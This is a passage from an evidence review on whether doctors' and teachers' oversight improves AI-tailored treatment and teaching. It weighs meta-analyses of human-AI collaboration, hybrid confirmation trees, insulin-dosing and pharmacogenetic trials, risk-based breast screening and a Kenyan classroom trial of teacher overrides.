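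The results also depended on the type of task. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27, when they chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 when they produced something open-ended, such as a text, although that gain could be due to chance. Choosing a drug or a pupil's next exercise means picking from fixed options, while writing an individualised education programme is closer to open-ended work. A teacher who edits an AI's draft programme might therefore have a better chance of improving on what either would do alone than one who approves the AI's choice of exercise.

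These averages cover very different experiments, so a hospital shouldn't expect any of them to predict its own results. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that review can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy, if it prevents rare and very serious errors.

### Newer AI and clinical studies

Most of the AI in those experiments could only classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated their review in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, much the same pattern as in the earlier review.

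Only 171 of the 1,955 results (9%) came with a measure of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether people help the AI. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which would catch a common error but could easily miss a rare one.

In the new analysis, people and AI together did better when each handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The finding is consistent with the Danish antibiotic simulation, in which the algorithm decided the clear cases and doctors decided the uncertain ones.

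Reviews limited to medicine draw on less evidence. In 2025 Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone, and no better than whichever of the two did better alone. This is a weaker result than finding that the combination did worse, because a doctor's review may make no difference to accuracy.

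Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked for studies of doctors working with language models and found ten that met their standards. Only two or three measured the same thing, so the pooled figures are very uncertain:

| Measure | Studies | Doctors with AI compared with doctors alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
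| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as accurate | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | 4.9 points higher | 0.7 to 9.1 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.2 minutes shorter to 5.0 longer |

The first interval is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The second looks better, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the result of a new study would probably fall anywhere from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. Documents that doctors wrote with AI were better overall but had factual error rates of about 26–36%. In studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors with AI did not consistently outperform it.

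In the 2026 trial *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which used a newer model, clinicians listed possible diagnoses for difficult written cases of kidney disease. Their first three answers included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it, while the figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%. With AI, the clinicians thus closed about half of the gap, as people did in the 2024 analysis. The AI rarely led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so most of the remaining 20-point gap must have come from their not adopting the AI's right answers.

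This evidence reveals little about tailoring. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues found 140 studies of health professionals working with AI, published between 2015 and October 2025. Most were about interpreting diagnostic information, such as scans, and fewer were about choosing treatment. One reason may be that a diagnosis is easier to check than a choice of drug.

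Evidence on teaching is scarcer still, and the 2024 analysis has no separate result for it. *AutoAnalysis* began partly from reviews of generative AI in education, but an experiment in which a student writes an essay with a chatbot does not test a teacher's oversight of tailored lessons. The nearest comparison is probably the experiment in which tutors judged praise. They did slightly better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, which is the usual pattern when the AI is stronger.

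### The argument that review will lower accuracy

The 2024 analysis suggests that having doctors check AI's work will make care worse if AI becomes better than doctors at most tasks. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make this case in an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

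The essay argues that AI is overtaking doctors. In 159 simulated consultations, for instance, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and family doctors in 37%. The essay also argues that doctors are poor judges of when to overrule a better system. They distrust algorithms, and the essay cites evidence that highly trained experts distrust them most. Doctors may also lose the skill they need to check the AI's work as they come to rely on it. In one study the essay cites, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on diagnostic cases, while doctors using it had 76%.

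Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulated consultations. They also note that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, for example with unusual cases, and that language models still behave unpredictably in some tests. Doctors also have to carry out physical procedures, and current rules on payment and liability assume that a clinician is in charge. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, adds that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

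The essay also treats old evidence inconsistently. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But the 106 experiments behind its second step are also old, the latest dating from June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* partly offsets this weakness by finding a similar shortfall with generative AI.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. That may be true, but it concerns what patients want rather than whether physicians or language models are more accurate.

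The physician Sumant Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Medicine has a long history of measuring steps in care, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, and then finding that better scores did not make patients healthier. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The same objection applies to the evidence for review, since most of it also comes from scores on written cases.

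For tailored treatment, the essay's argument is strongest when the database contains nearly everything relevant and the doctor adds only an opinion, and weaker when the doctor has useful information that the database lacks. Experiments with written cases leave out this kind of information. The argument also assumes the usual form of review, in which the doctor looks at the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it.

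### Experts who never learn when the AI was wrong

People might review an AI better if they could find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most participants did not have that chance. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the correct answers. Only ten papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

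With this feedback, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two, with a g of 0.12. Without it they did worse, at −0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger among experiments in which the AI explained its answers:

| Experiments with explanations | Compared with the better of people or AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answers | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
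| Participants did not | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This makes sense if explanations mainly help people who can find out which ones accompany correct answers. A radiologist who reads 100 persuasive explanations but never hears how the cases turned out has no way to learn which ones to distrust.

However, the evidence is limited, because the positive figure rests on 24 results and no experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or go without it. Experiments with feedback may have used tasks that people were already better at. Berger and colleagues found the same direction of effect when they adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, but they say that only new experiments can establish the cause.

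Doctors who choose treatments rarely get this kind of feedback, and the doctors in the experiment with 60 invented patients still believed in meaningless labels even though they saw results immediately. Feedback would be easier to arrange in a classroom. A teacher who thinks that a tutoring program has underestimated a pupil's grasp of a skill can check within minutes by setting a problem on it.

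### Combining separate judgements

Another way to avoid bad reviewing is to have a person and an AI answer without seeing each other's answers, then combine the answers using a fixed rule. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a test of this by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues. They took more than 2,100 written cases with known diagnoses, and over 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five AI models had given for them. They then simulated groups on a computer and combined the members' answers.

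Groups of AI models beat 85% of the individual professionals. But groups of people and AI together beat all-human and all-AI groups, and those with several of each did best. Adding even one AI model to a human group, or one person to an AI group, raised accuracy substantially. People and AI tended to make different mistakes, so when the models failed, a person often knew the answer.

This is good evidence that human judgement can still improve on AI that is better than most individual professionals. But the cases involved only diagnosis, not the choice of treatment, and few clinics can ask several doctors about every patient.

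The hybrid confirmation tree needs fewer people. It is the arrangement in which a doctor and a program judge each case separately and a second doctor decides only when they differ. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, work out how accurate it should be. Let p be each doctor's accuracy and q the AI's, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The tree is right in a share of cases equal to

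pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

The three terms cover cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right, where only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees with the first, and where only the AI is right and the second doctor agrees with the AI.

Suppose 100 patients each need one of two drugs. Doctors pick the better drug 80% of the time and the AI 85%.

| First doctor | AI | Patients | Second doctor | Patients who get the better drug |
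|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68 | Not needed | 68 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Right 80% of the time | 9.6 |
| Wrong | Right | 17 | Right 80% of the time | 13.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Not needed | 0 |

When a doctor and the AI each choose a drug and a second doctor settles any disagreement, about 91 of 100 patients get the better drug, compared with 80 for one doctor and 85 for the AI alone. A majority vote of three doctors would reach about 90. This decision tree uses an average of 1.29 doctors per patient, compared with 2.32 for the vote, even if the third doctor votes only when the first two disagree.

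The advantage disappears if the AI is much better than the doctors. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree is right 94.4% of the time, because the second doctor sometimes overrules a correct answer. The advantage can also disappear if the same patients are difficult for both the doctors and the AI. If the original accuracies hold but the first doctor and the AI are both wrong about ten patients instead of three, they disagree about only 15. If those are hard cases, in which the second doctor is right 60% of the time, 84 patients get the better drug, one fewer than with the AI alone.

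Real data look more like this second example. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to old records of human and AI judgements in six datasets, covering skin cancer, faked videos, political forecasts and rearrests. The tree was more accurate than three-person majority votes by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and used 28–44% fewer human decisions. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets.

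A hospital that has decided to keep doctors involved may care more about how the tree compares with ordinary AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, with doctors judging skin growths or growths in the bowel. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. In the medical datasets, the gain was about one to five points.

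People who had already formed an opinion seldom changed it. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend and sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The price was less protection against the AI's errors:

| Kind of disagreement | Cases per 100 | Right in the end with advice | Right in the end with the tree |
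|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| The AI was wrong | 13 | 10 | 6 |

The tree does better because the AI was right more than half the time. With the same figures, ordinary advice would be better in a clinic where the AI's rare errors could kill and its correct advice made little difference.

The comparison also favours the tree, which consults a second person in 20–49% of cases, while ordinary advice uses only one person. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra labour. A hospital could use that labour well by making senior doctors the second person consulted, since weaker performers gained 17 points over ordinary advice when their partner was among the best. However, the researchers assembled the tree afterwards from people's unaided answers, so nobody in these studies worked in one. A doctor who knew that an AI and perhaps a colleague would also judge the case might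 take less care.

The tree suits decisions with two options better than open-ended ones. Two doctors and a program could easily propose three different drug combinations for a cancer patient, as tumour boards in different cities have done. A school could use the tree for an occasional yes-or-no decision, such as whether a pupil should join an extra maths group.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

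A hospital that shows doctors an AI's answer can do so before or after they give their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. In one group, the AI analysed the case before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. The software could also list where the doctor and the AI agreed and differed, with comments on each diagnosis.

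Physicians who did not know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors in both arrangements scored higher than doctors without AI. The three-point difference between the arrangements could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those in the other arrangement. Neither group scored higher than the AI alone. The AI's score comes from only 30 answers, too few to determine whether it was really better than the doctors who used it.

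Doctors using GPT-4 had earlier scored 76% on these same six cases, while the AI alone scored 92%, the result that Emanuel and colleagues cite. A different way of working with the AI seems to have closed much of that gap, although the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with such tools. How much human involvement lowers scores therefore depends partly on how the collaboration is designed.

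The gain in the doctor-first group may be somewhat inflated. Its starting score of 75% came from the same doctors' first answers, so the rise to 82% includes any gain from looking at the case a second time. After the doctors saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The AI's answers were less independent when doctors answered first, an order intended to protect the doctors' own independence. Doctors pasted their answers into the program along with the case, although the program was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of doctor-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. If the AI repeated a doctor's wrong diagnosis, the doctor might take it as confirmation, which is another form of correlation neglect.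 Designers could prevent this by having the program record its answer before it receives the doctor's and show it only after the doctor has answered.

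## Patient trials of tailored treatment under medical review

Most comparisons of doctors and AI score their performance on written cases. In a trial with patients, researchers can instead measure blood sugar, side effects or cancers. But the main trials of tailored treatment had only two groups, and none compared an algorithm's choices with and without a doctor's review.

### Insulin doses approved on the morning round

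Many people with type 2 diabetes eventually need insulin, and the wrong dose can leave their blood sugar too high or dangerously low. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a program that works out insulin doses from hospital records. They recruited 149 patients with poorly controlled diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai.

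Specialists first chose each patient's insulin schedule, such as one long-acting injection a day or extra injections at meals. For 75 patients, the program then calculated the doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors confirmed or changed them on the morning round. For the other 74, senior specialists with more than ten years' experience set the doses without the program. Both groups continued this way for five days. Researchers measured how much of the time blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, using a wearable glucose sensor whose readings neither patients nor their doctors saw. The average was 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with the senior specialists.

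Ying and colleagues ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Their margin was six percentage points of time in the target range, or about 86 minutes a day. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the program's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The lower end is within the margin, so the program passed. With reviewed AI doses, a patient might spend about 40 minutes a day less in the target range, or almost two hours more. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

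Doctors accepted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations and overrode eight, or about 1%. The overrides can't have changed the average time in the target range much. The program's 75 patients had about 375 days of treatment between them, so even if each override had turned a day spent entirely outside the range into one spent entirely inside it, the average would have risen by only about two percentage points. If each override had added six hours in range, which is still generous, the rise would have been about half a point.

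So the good result came almost entirely from doses that the program proposed and doctors approved unchanged. The review is still useful if it stops a rare overdose, which may be its main purpose, though preventing one would hardly change the average. But we can't tell from the trial whether the eight overrides were wise, or whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous dose among the hundreds they approved.

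A trial comparing the same program with and without review would need roughly 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain from review, if patients vary as much as they did in Shanghai. It would be cheaper to randomise only when a doctor wanted to change a dose, assigning the patient either the doctor's dose or the program's. Doctors could reasonably refuse to take part when they thought a dose was dangerous, so such a trial would measure the value of ordinary adjustments but not of emergency ones.

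The trial also excluded many patients for whom a doctor's knowledge might matter most, including surgical patients and those with severe kidney disease or severe infections. And the doctors had already contributed by choosing the insulin schedule. In an earlier study of 16 hospital patients, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, doctors adopted 90.2% of an AI's dosing recommendations, departing from its advice about nine times as often as the Shanghai doctors did. That study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether this helped the patients.

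### Insulin without a doctor's approval

Closed-loop insulin systems read a glucose sensor and continuously adjust an insulin pump without a doctor approving each dose. Ying and colleagues cite trials in which these systems improved blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes, so good dosing doesn't always require that approval.

Still, a closed-loop system can correct its own mistakes quickly, because it soon measures the effect of its last adjustment. The Shanghai program set doses for a whole day from a few fingertip readings, so a bad dose had longer to do harm, which makes a daily check by a doctor more valuable. The systems also differ in too many other ways for us to estimate the effect of review by comparing their results. The trials collected in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* range from dosing advice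 to automated pumps, with different patients, comparisons and lengths of treatment.

Trials of dosing advice have produced mixed results. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a review of technology for type 1 diabetes, describes a six-month trial by Nimri and colleagues with 122 people who used insulin pumps. An AI's dose adjustments were not inferior to intensive adjustment by physicians. Patients spent 50.2% of the time in the target glucose range with the AI and 51.6% with the physicians, according to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*. In a three-month trial with 80 people who injected their insulin, advice from a different system did not significantly increase time in range.

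Another trial, which Ying and colleagues cite, tested d-Nav, an app that adjusts insulin every one to four weeks. Health professionals who used the app controlled patients' blood sugar better than those who worked without it. The app augmented the professionals' work, but the trial does not show whether the app would have done as well alone.

### Gene-guided prescribing in seven countries

Insulin doses produce a result within hours, but a gene-guided prescription may prevent a side effect that most patients would never have had, so researchers need thousands of patients to test it. *A 12-gene pharmacogenetic panel to prevent adverse drug reactions* (Swen, van der Wouden and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest such trial, PREPARE. It enrolled 6,944 patients in Austria, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Spain and Britain who were starting a drug for which Dutch guidelines give gene-based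 advice.

The researchers randomly assigned whole countries to start with either gene-guided prescribing or ordinary care, and each country switched after 19 months. In the gene-guided periods, doctors and pharmacists received the test results and the guideline's advice within a week of the first dose. They could ignore the advice, and accepted 69.9% of the recommendations, within the wide range that hospitals report for gene-based alerts. In the ordinary-care periods, the laboratory tested patients' genes only after follow-up ended, so that the researchers could identify those whose results would have warranted a different drug or dose.

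Among patients with such an "actionable" result, 21.0% had a clinically relevant adverse reaction within 12 weeks under gene-guided care, compared with 27.7% under ordinary care. The risk fell by about 24%. The 30% reduction that Swen and colleagues describe is a reduction in the odds.

The trouble is that patients whose genes called for no change benefited just as much. Curtis (2023), in *Large, real-world study of pharmacogenetic testing to guide treatment shows it doesn't work*, worked out their results by subtraction:

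| What the gene test called for | Adverse reactions, ordinary care | Adverse reactions, gene-guided care | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of drug or dose | 27.7% (231 of 833) | 21.0% (152 of 725) | About 7 points |
| No change | 28.8% (703 of 2,437) | 21.7% (476 of 2,198) | About 7 points |

If changing the prescription prevented the reactions, the fall should have been much larger in the first row. Curtis suggests that the pattern arose because patients and doctors knew when gene testing was guiding treatment. Patients may have reported fewer symptoms as a result, and doctors may have blamed the drug less often. Doctors may also have prescribed more carefully for everyone. Outside assessors who did not know the patients' groups agreed well with the study teams' ratings of severity and cause, but they couldn't assess symptoms that patients never mentioned.

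*Evaluating genotype–treatment interactions for high-risk medications in British general practice* lists other weaknesses in the trial. More patients dropped out of the gene-guided group, and results differed between countries. In Slovenia, for example, adverse reactions were more common under gene-guided care. The review *Pharmacogenomics in the UK National Health Service* notes that the trial's researchers have published a rebuttal.

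Curtis concludes that the testing had no benefit, but the data don't support so strong a claim. A rough calculation, ignoring the grouping by country, gives a margin of error of about five percentage points on the difference between the two falls. The changes of drug or dose might therefore have spared four or five patients in 100 an adverse reaction, or none. The trial's main outcome was also poorly suited to some of the drugs. Clopidogrel was the second most common drug in the trial, and the danger for a patient who can't activate it is another stroke rather than a side effect. Switching such a patient to ticagrelor might have prevented the stroke but caused a bleed, and the main outcome would have counted only the bleed.

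PREPARE can't isolate the value of the doctors' review, because no group received the gene-based changes automatically. In the table, however, patients with recommendations did not gain more than the rest, which hints that doctors added little by following the good recommendations and rejecting the bad ones. Doctors could exercise that judgement only for patients with recommendations, so if it had helped much, those patients should have gained more.

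The case for testing is stronger where one gene has a large effect on how patients respond to a dangerous drug. *Clinical Benefits and Utility of Pretherapeutic DPYD and UGT1A1 Testing* examines the patients in one PREPARE country who had cancers of the digestive system. Gene-guided doses of two kinds of chemotherapy reduced the share of patients with clinically relevant toxic effects. The analysis counted only documented severe effects, which two trained investigators reviewed. Severe effects are harder to overlook or dismiss than mild ones. However, treatment was still open-label, and the two groups were studied one after the other.

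*PHOENIX*, a pilot trial in Glasgow hospitals, addresses several of the criticisms. It randomly assigns individual patients, and the people who judge the outcomes don't know who had gene-guided care. Like PREPARE, it compares gene-guided with ordinary prescribing, so it will be a better test of the genetic guidance than of the doctors' role in using it.

### Breast screening set by risk

WISDOM, an American trial of breast cancer screening, sent advice directly to the women, whereas in PREPARE the advice went through doctors. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, by Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, reports on 28,372 women aged 40 to 74. The trial randomly assigned 14,160 of them to a mammogram every year and 14,212 to a schedule based on their own risk. The risk estimate combined a standard formula, which includes age, family history and breast density, with a polygenic score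 and a test of nine genes in which rare variants can greatly raise the risk.

| Risk category | Share of women | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | A scan every six months, alternating mammograms and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) |
| Elevated | 8% | A mammogram every year and counselling on how to lower the risk |
| Average | 63% | A mammogram every two years |
| Lowest, under 50 | 27% | No screening until age 50 or until the risk rises |

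The trial mainly tested whether less screening for most women would let more cancers reach stage IIB or beyond, when they are harder to treat. After a median of 5.1 years, 21 women in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group had such a cancer. The yearly rates were 30 and 48 cases per 100,000 women, or 18 fewer in the risk-based group (95% confidence interval from 40 fewer to 4 more).

The trial's margin for non-inferiority was 50 extra cases per 100,000 women a year, which was very loose because it would have allowed the rate of advanced cancers to double. But the result would have passed a much stricter test, since the interval allows for at most about four extra cases. The result doesn't establish that the risk-based schedule is better. Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, an announcement from the university that coordinated the trial,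 writes that the approach can lower the chance of more advanced cancers. But with only 52 such cancers in total, the difference could be due to chance.

Women in the highest category had no cancers at stage IIB or beyond, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The trial's rates imply about 19 invasive cancers among these 291 women. About one in eight invasive cancers across the trial was that advanced, so only two or three would be expected in this group, and finding none is not very surprising.

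Most biopsies, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing, find no cancer. The researchers had also hoped that the risk-based schedule would lead to fewer biopsies, but there were 1,029 in the risk-based group and 943 in the annual group, a difference that could be due to chance.

One reason is that the two groups' screening differed much less than planned. If every woman had followed the advice for her starting category, the risk-based group would have had about 42 mammograms per 100 women a year and the annual group 100. The recorded figures were 43 and 47. Some mammograms probably went unrecorded, since many women stopped filling in the yearly questionnaires. Even so, women in the annual group seem to have had a mammogram about every two years, while many lower-risk women in the risk-based group had more than advised. Between 45% and 60% of women kept to their assigned schedule in the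 early years, and 20–30% did later. Women at elevated risk also had more MRI scans, which the trial's advice for them did not include.

These departures were overrides, but nobody recorded the reasons. Women and their doctors were reluctant to screen less, and the usual guidelines and reminder letters often contradicted the trial's advice. A woman who had a mammogram at 45 against the advice might have found a lump, or might have received her clinic's annual reminder. The trial therefore can't show whether women departed from the algorithm's advice for good reasons or out of habit.

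It also cannot show what a doctor's involvement would have added. Fiscalini, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening*, describe a study that ran entirely online. Women with a high-risk gene variant heard from a genetic counsellor, and a breast health specialist contacted those with the highest estimated risk for their age. Most of the others received their schedule through a website. Esserman and colleagues suspect that bypassing family doctors reduced adherence, because these doctors often decide who gets screened. If so, doctors might add more by persuading women to follow good advice than by correcting the advice. A future trial could test this by sending half the recommendations through women's own doctors.

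The polygenic score was only one part of the intervention and changed the risk category of 10–14% of women, so the trial mainly tests risk-based screening as a whole. A European trial, MyPeBS, is testing a similar approach and should report in 2027.

### Telling people their polygenic scores

Other trials have tested the scores more directly by telling only some participants their result. *Effects of polygenic risk score communication on health outcomes* pools 27 of these trials, all completed by March 2025. Most concerned cancer, heart disease or diabetes, and 21 recruited mainly healthy people. The analysis found no statistically significant effect on any of the 22 outcomes that two or more trials had measured, including diet, exercise, weight, blood pressure, anxiety and attendance at screening.

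Many of the trials were small, so the analysis can't rule out a useful effect on some of the outcomes it measured. People who learned their scores were 1.5 times as likely to take a statin, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 2.29. If 20 people in 100 would take one anyway, that interval corresponds to about 20 to 46 taking one after learning their score. The interval for disease itself is even wider, from about a third of the usual rate to nearly three times that rate. By contrast, the average effect on exercise was very close to zero, and the interval includes only small effects.

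Researchers have often described these results too favourably. In 15 trials, the abstract made a positive claim about the scores, but only five of those trials had any statistically significant result to support it.

These results don't show whether a clinician's involvement makes disclosure more effective, because they compare people who learned their scores with people who didn't. Statin use and cholesterol came closer to a clear effect than exercise did, perhaps because patients usually need a doctor to prescribe a statin but can exercise on their own. However, with 22 outcomes, a few would come close to a clear effect by chance.

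WISDOM provides similar, tentative evidence. In the highest-risk category, the share of women taking drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer rose from 5% to 10%. These women learned that their risk was high and also heard from a specialist, so either could explain the rise. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups: people who receive a score, a consultation, both or neither.

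### Other trials with patient outcomes

The most striking result for patients comes from a study of pneumonia care. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes how Dean and colleagues studied decision-support software for 6,848 American patients. With the software, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower after adjustment for differences between patients. If eight in 100 patients would have died without the software, about five would die with it. More patients also went straight home. This is a large benefit, but it reflects the software's advice and clinicians' decisions together, and doctors' overrides could have made it larger or smaller.

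The same review covers a trial of brachytherapy, which treats cancer with radiation sources placed inside the body. Treatment plans made with AI were no worse than the usual ones by the trial's standard and took less time to prepare, but the trial had only 41 patients. The review also found better results when the software was part of the normal routine than when it only sent alerts. In another study it covers, software prompted doctors to talk with seriously ill patients about their care, and the share with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Ranji's objection applies here too, since the increase doesn't show that patients were better off.

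Few trials have yet tested AI advice on drugs in some of the areas where it could matter most. Older people with several diseases often take many medicines, and their doctors must weigh the risks of each combination. Yet only two of 19 randomised trials in *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* tested AI or machine learning. Eight tested software with fixed rules, and the other nine tested phone apps, text reminders and similar tools.

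Short trials may also miss the benefits and harms of overrides. *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, a trial at 30 health centres in Beijing, measured what doctors did and patients' short-term results over six months, with longer-term follow-up planned until June 2026. Kidney disease usually worsens over years, so a doctor's decision to reject the software's advice may look right at six months even if results at three years would show it was wrong.

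## Classroom trials of tailored teaching under teacher control

In Kenya, researchers let some teachers replace the exercises that software chose for their pupils, while other teachers had to accept the software's choices. Comparing the two groups gives a direct estimate of the effect of letting teachers override the software, a comparison that the medical trials lack.

Overseeing tailored teaching can mean choosing content, checking the messages that software drafts for pupils, or keeping pupils working on the exercises. An adult who does one of these jobs well may add little by doing another, so a trial of one is weak evidence about the others.

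### The power to override in Kenya

EIDU, an education company, supplies Kenyan schools with cheap smartphones that young pupils take turns using in class. Its app contains short sets of reading and number exercises that follow the national curriculum. A neural network uses each pupil's history to choose the exercises most likely to keep that pupil engaged, but a teacher can pick a different topic.

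Sun, Major and colleagues (2024), in *Teacher-AI collaboration in content recommendation for digital personalized learning among pre-primary learners*, randomly assigned 45 pre-primary classes, with 562 pupils, to versions of the app that did or did not let teachers override the software. Over nine weeks, pupils whose teachers had the override used the phone more and scored significantly higher on the app's exercises. Teachers' use of the lesson plans on the same phone did not change significantly, so the pupils' extra time does not seem to have reduced it.

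The scores don't show that pupils learned more, because they also depend on the mix of questions. A pupil who gets 60% of counting questions and 90% of shape questions right scores 75% if the software sets equal numbers of each. If the teacher has just taught shapes and makes three-quarters of the questions about them, the pupil scores 82.5% with the same knowledge. The extra time on the device may have given pupils useful practice, or teachers may have handed the phone round more often once they had some say in what was on it.

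In another study on the same platform, Sun, Major and colleagues compared different ways of ordering the exercises, including a sequence set by experts. Pupils' scores inside the app differed between the versions, but their results on a separate end-of-course assessment did not, which is a reason for caution.

Among the teachers who could override the app, those who made more varied choices, or changed them more often, did not have higher-scoring pupils. But the trial randomly assigned only the power to override, not how much teachers used it. Teachers whose pupils were struggling may have intervened more, which would hide any benefit. A few well-chosen overrides may also have been enough, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg, or having some control may have made teachers take more interest in the app. The trial had only 45 teachers, too few to separate these explanations with any confidence.

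The software selected exercises to keep pupils engaged rather than for how much they would learn, so a teacher who improves on its choices might not improve on those of a program trained to raise test results.

### Why teachers replaced the software's choice

The trial did not record teachers' reasons, but later interviews in Nairobi suggest some. *Integrating Digital Personalised Learning into Early-Grade Classroom Practice* (2025) reports that, among teachers who had the app without its lesson plans, some matched the exercises to that day's lesson, some avoided topics they had not yet taught, and some chose areas where their pupils were weak.

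Other teachers had lesson plans inside the app. Once they marked a lesson as finished, the software suggested exercises on the same topic. Of the 20 teachers interviewed in this group, 17 kept the suggestion. One of the other three had forgotten to mark the lesson as finished, so the software suggested the wrong topic and the teacher corrected it.

That teacher overrode the software because it had no record of what the class had done that morning. Once the software had this information, most teachers saw no reason to intervene. This suggests that schools could get some of the benefit of overrides by letting teachers enter what they have taught. The software would still lack what a teacher notices about an individual pupil. No one yet knows whether exercises that match the lesson teach more than exercises that match the pupil's own weaknesses.

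Teachers also decided who got the phone, and their judgement looks less helpful here. Of 19 teachers who answered a questionnaire, 16 said that pupils who finished their work quickly used the app more than others, usually because they were free first. Supplying more phones did not change this. The American teachers whose logs Jin and colleagues studied had the opposite habit, returning to pupils they had already helped.

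In early 2024, EIDU tried to spread use more evenly by testing a screen that showed teachers how long each pupil had spent on the app. The test covered 366,906 pupils in 4,151 schools. The screen raised total use only when it came with messages explaining the figures, and the researchers found no sign that use became more equal. The test was far larger than the override trial, but it can't confirm that trial's result because it tested the effect of giving teachers information rather than letting them change the content.

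### Tutors who checked every message

In Britain, Google and the education company Eedi tested a different kind of control. Eedi's mathematics platform sets multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception, such as thinking that squaring −2 gives −4. After a wrong answer, the platform can offer a written hint or open a text chat with a tutor.

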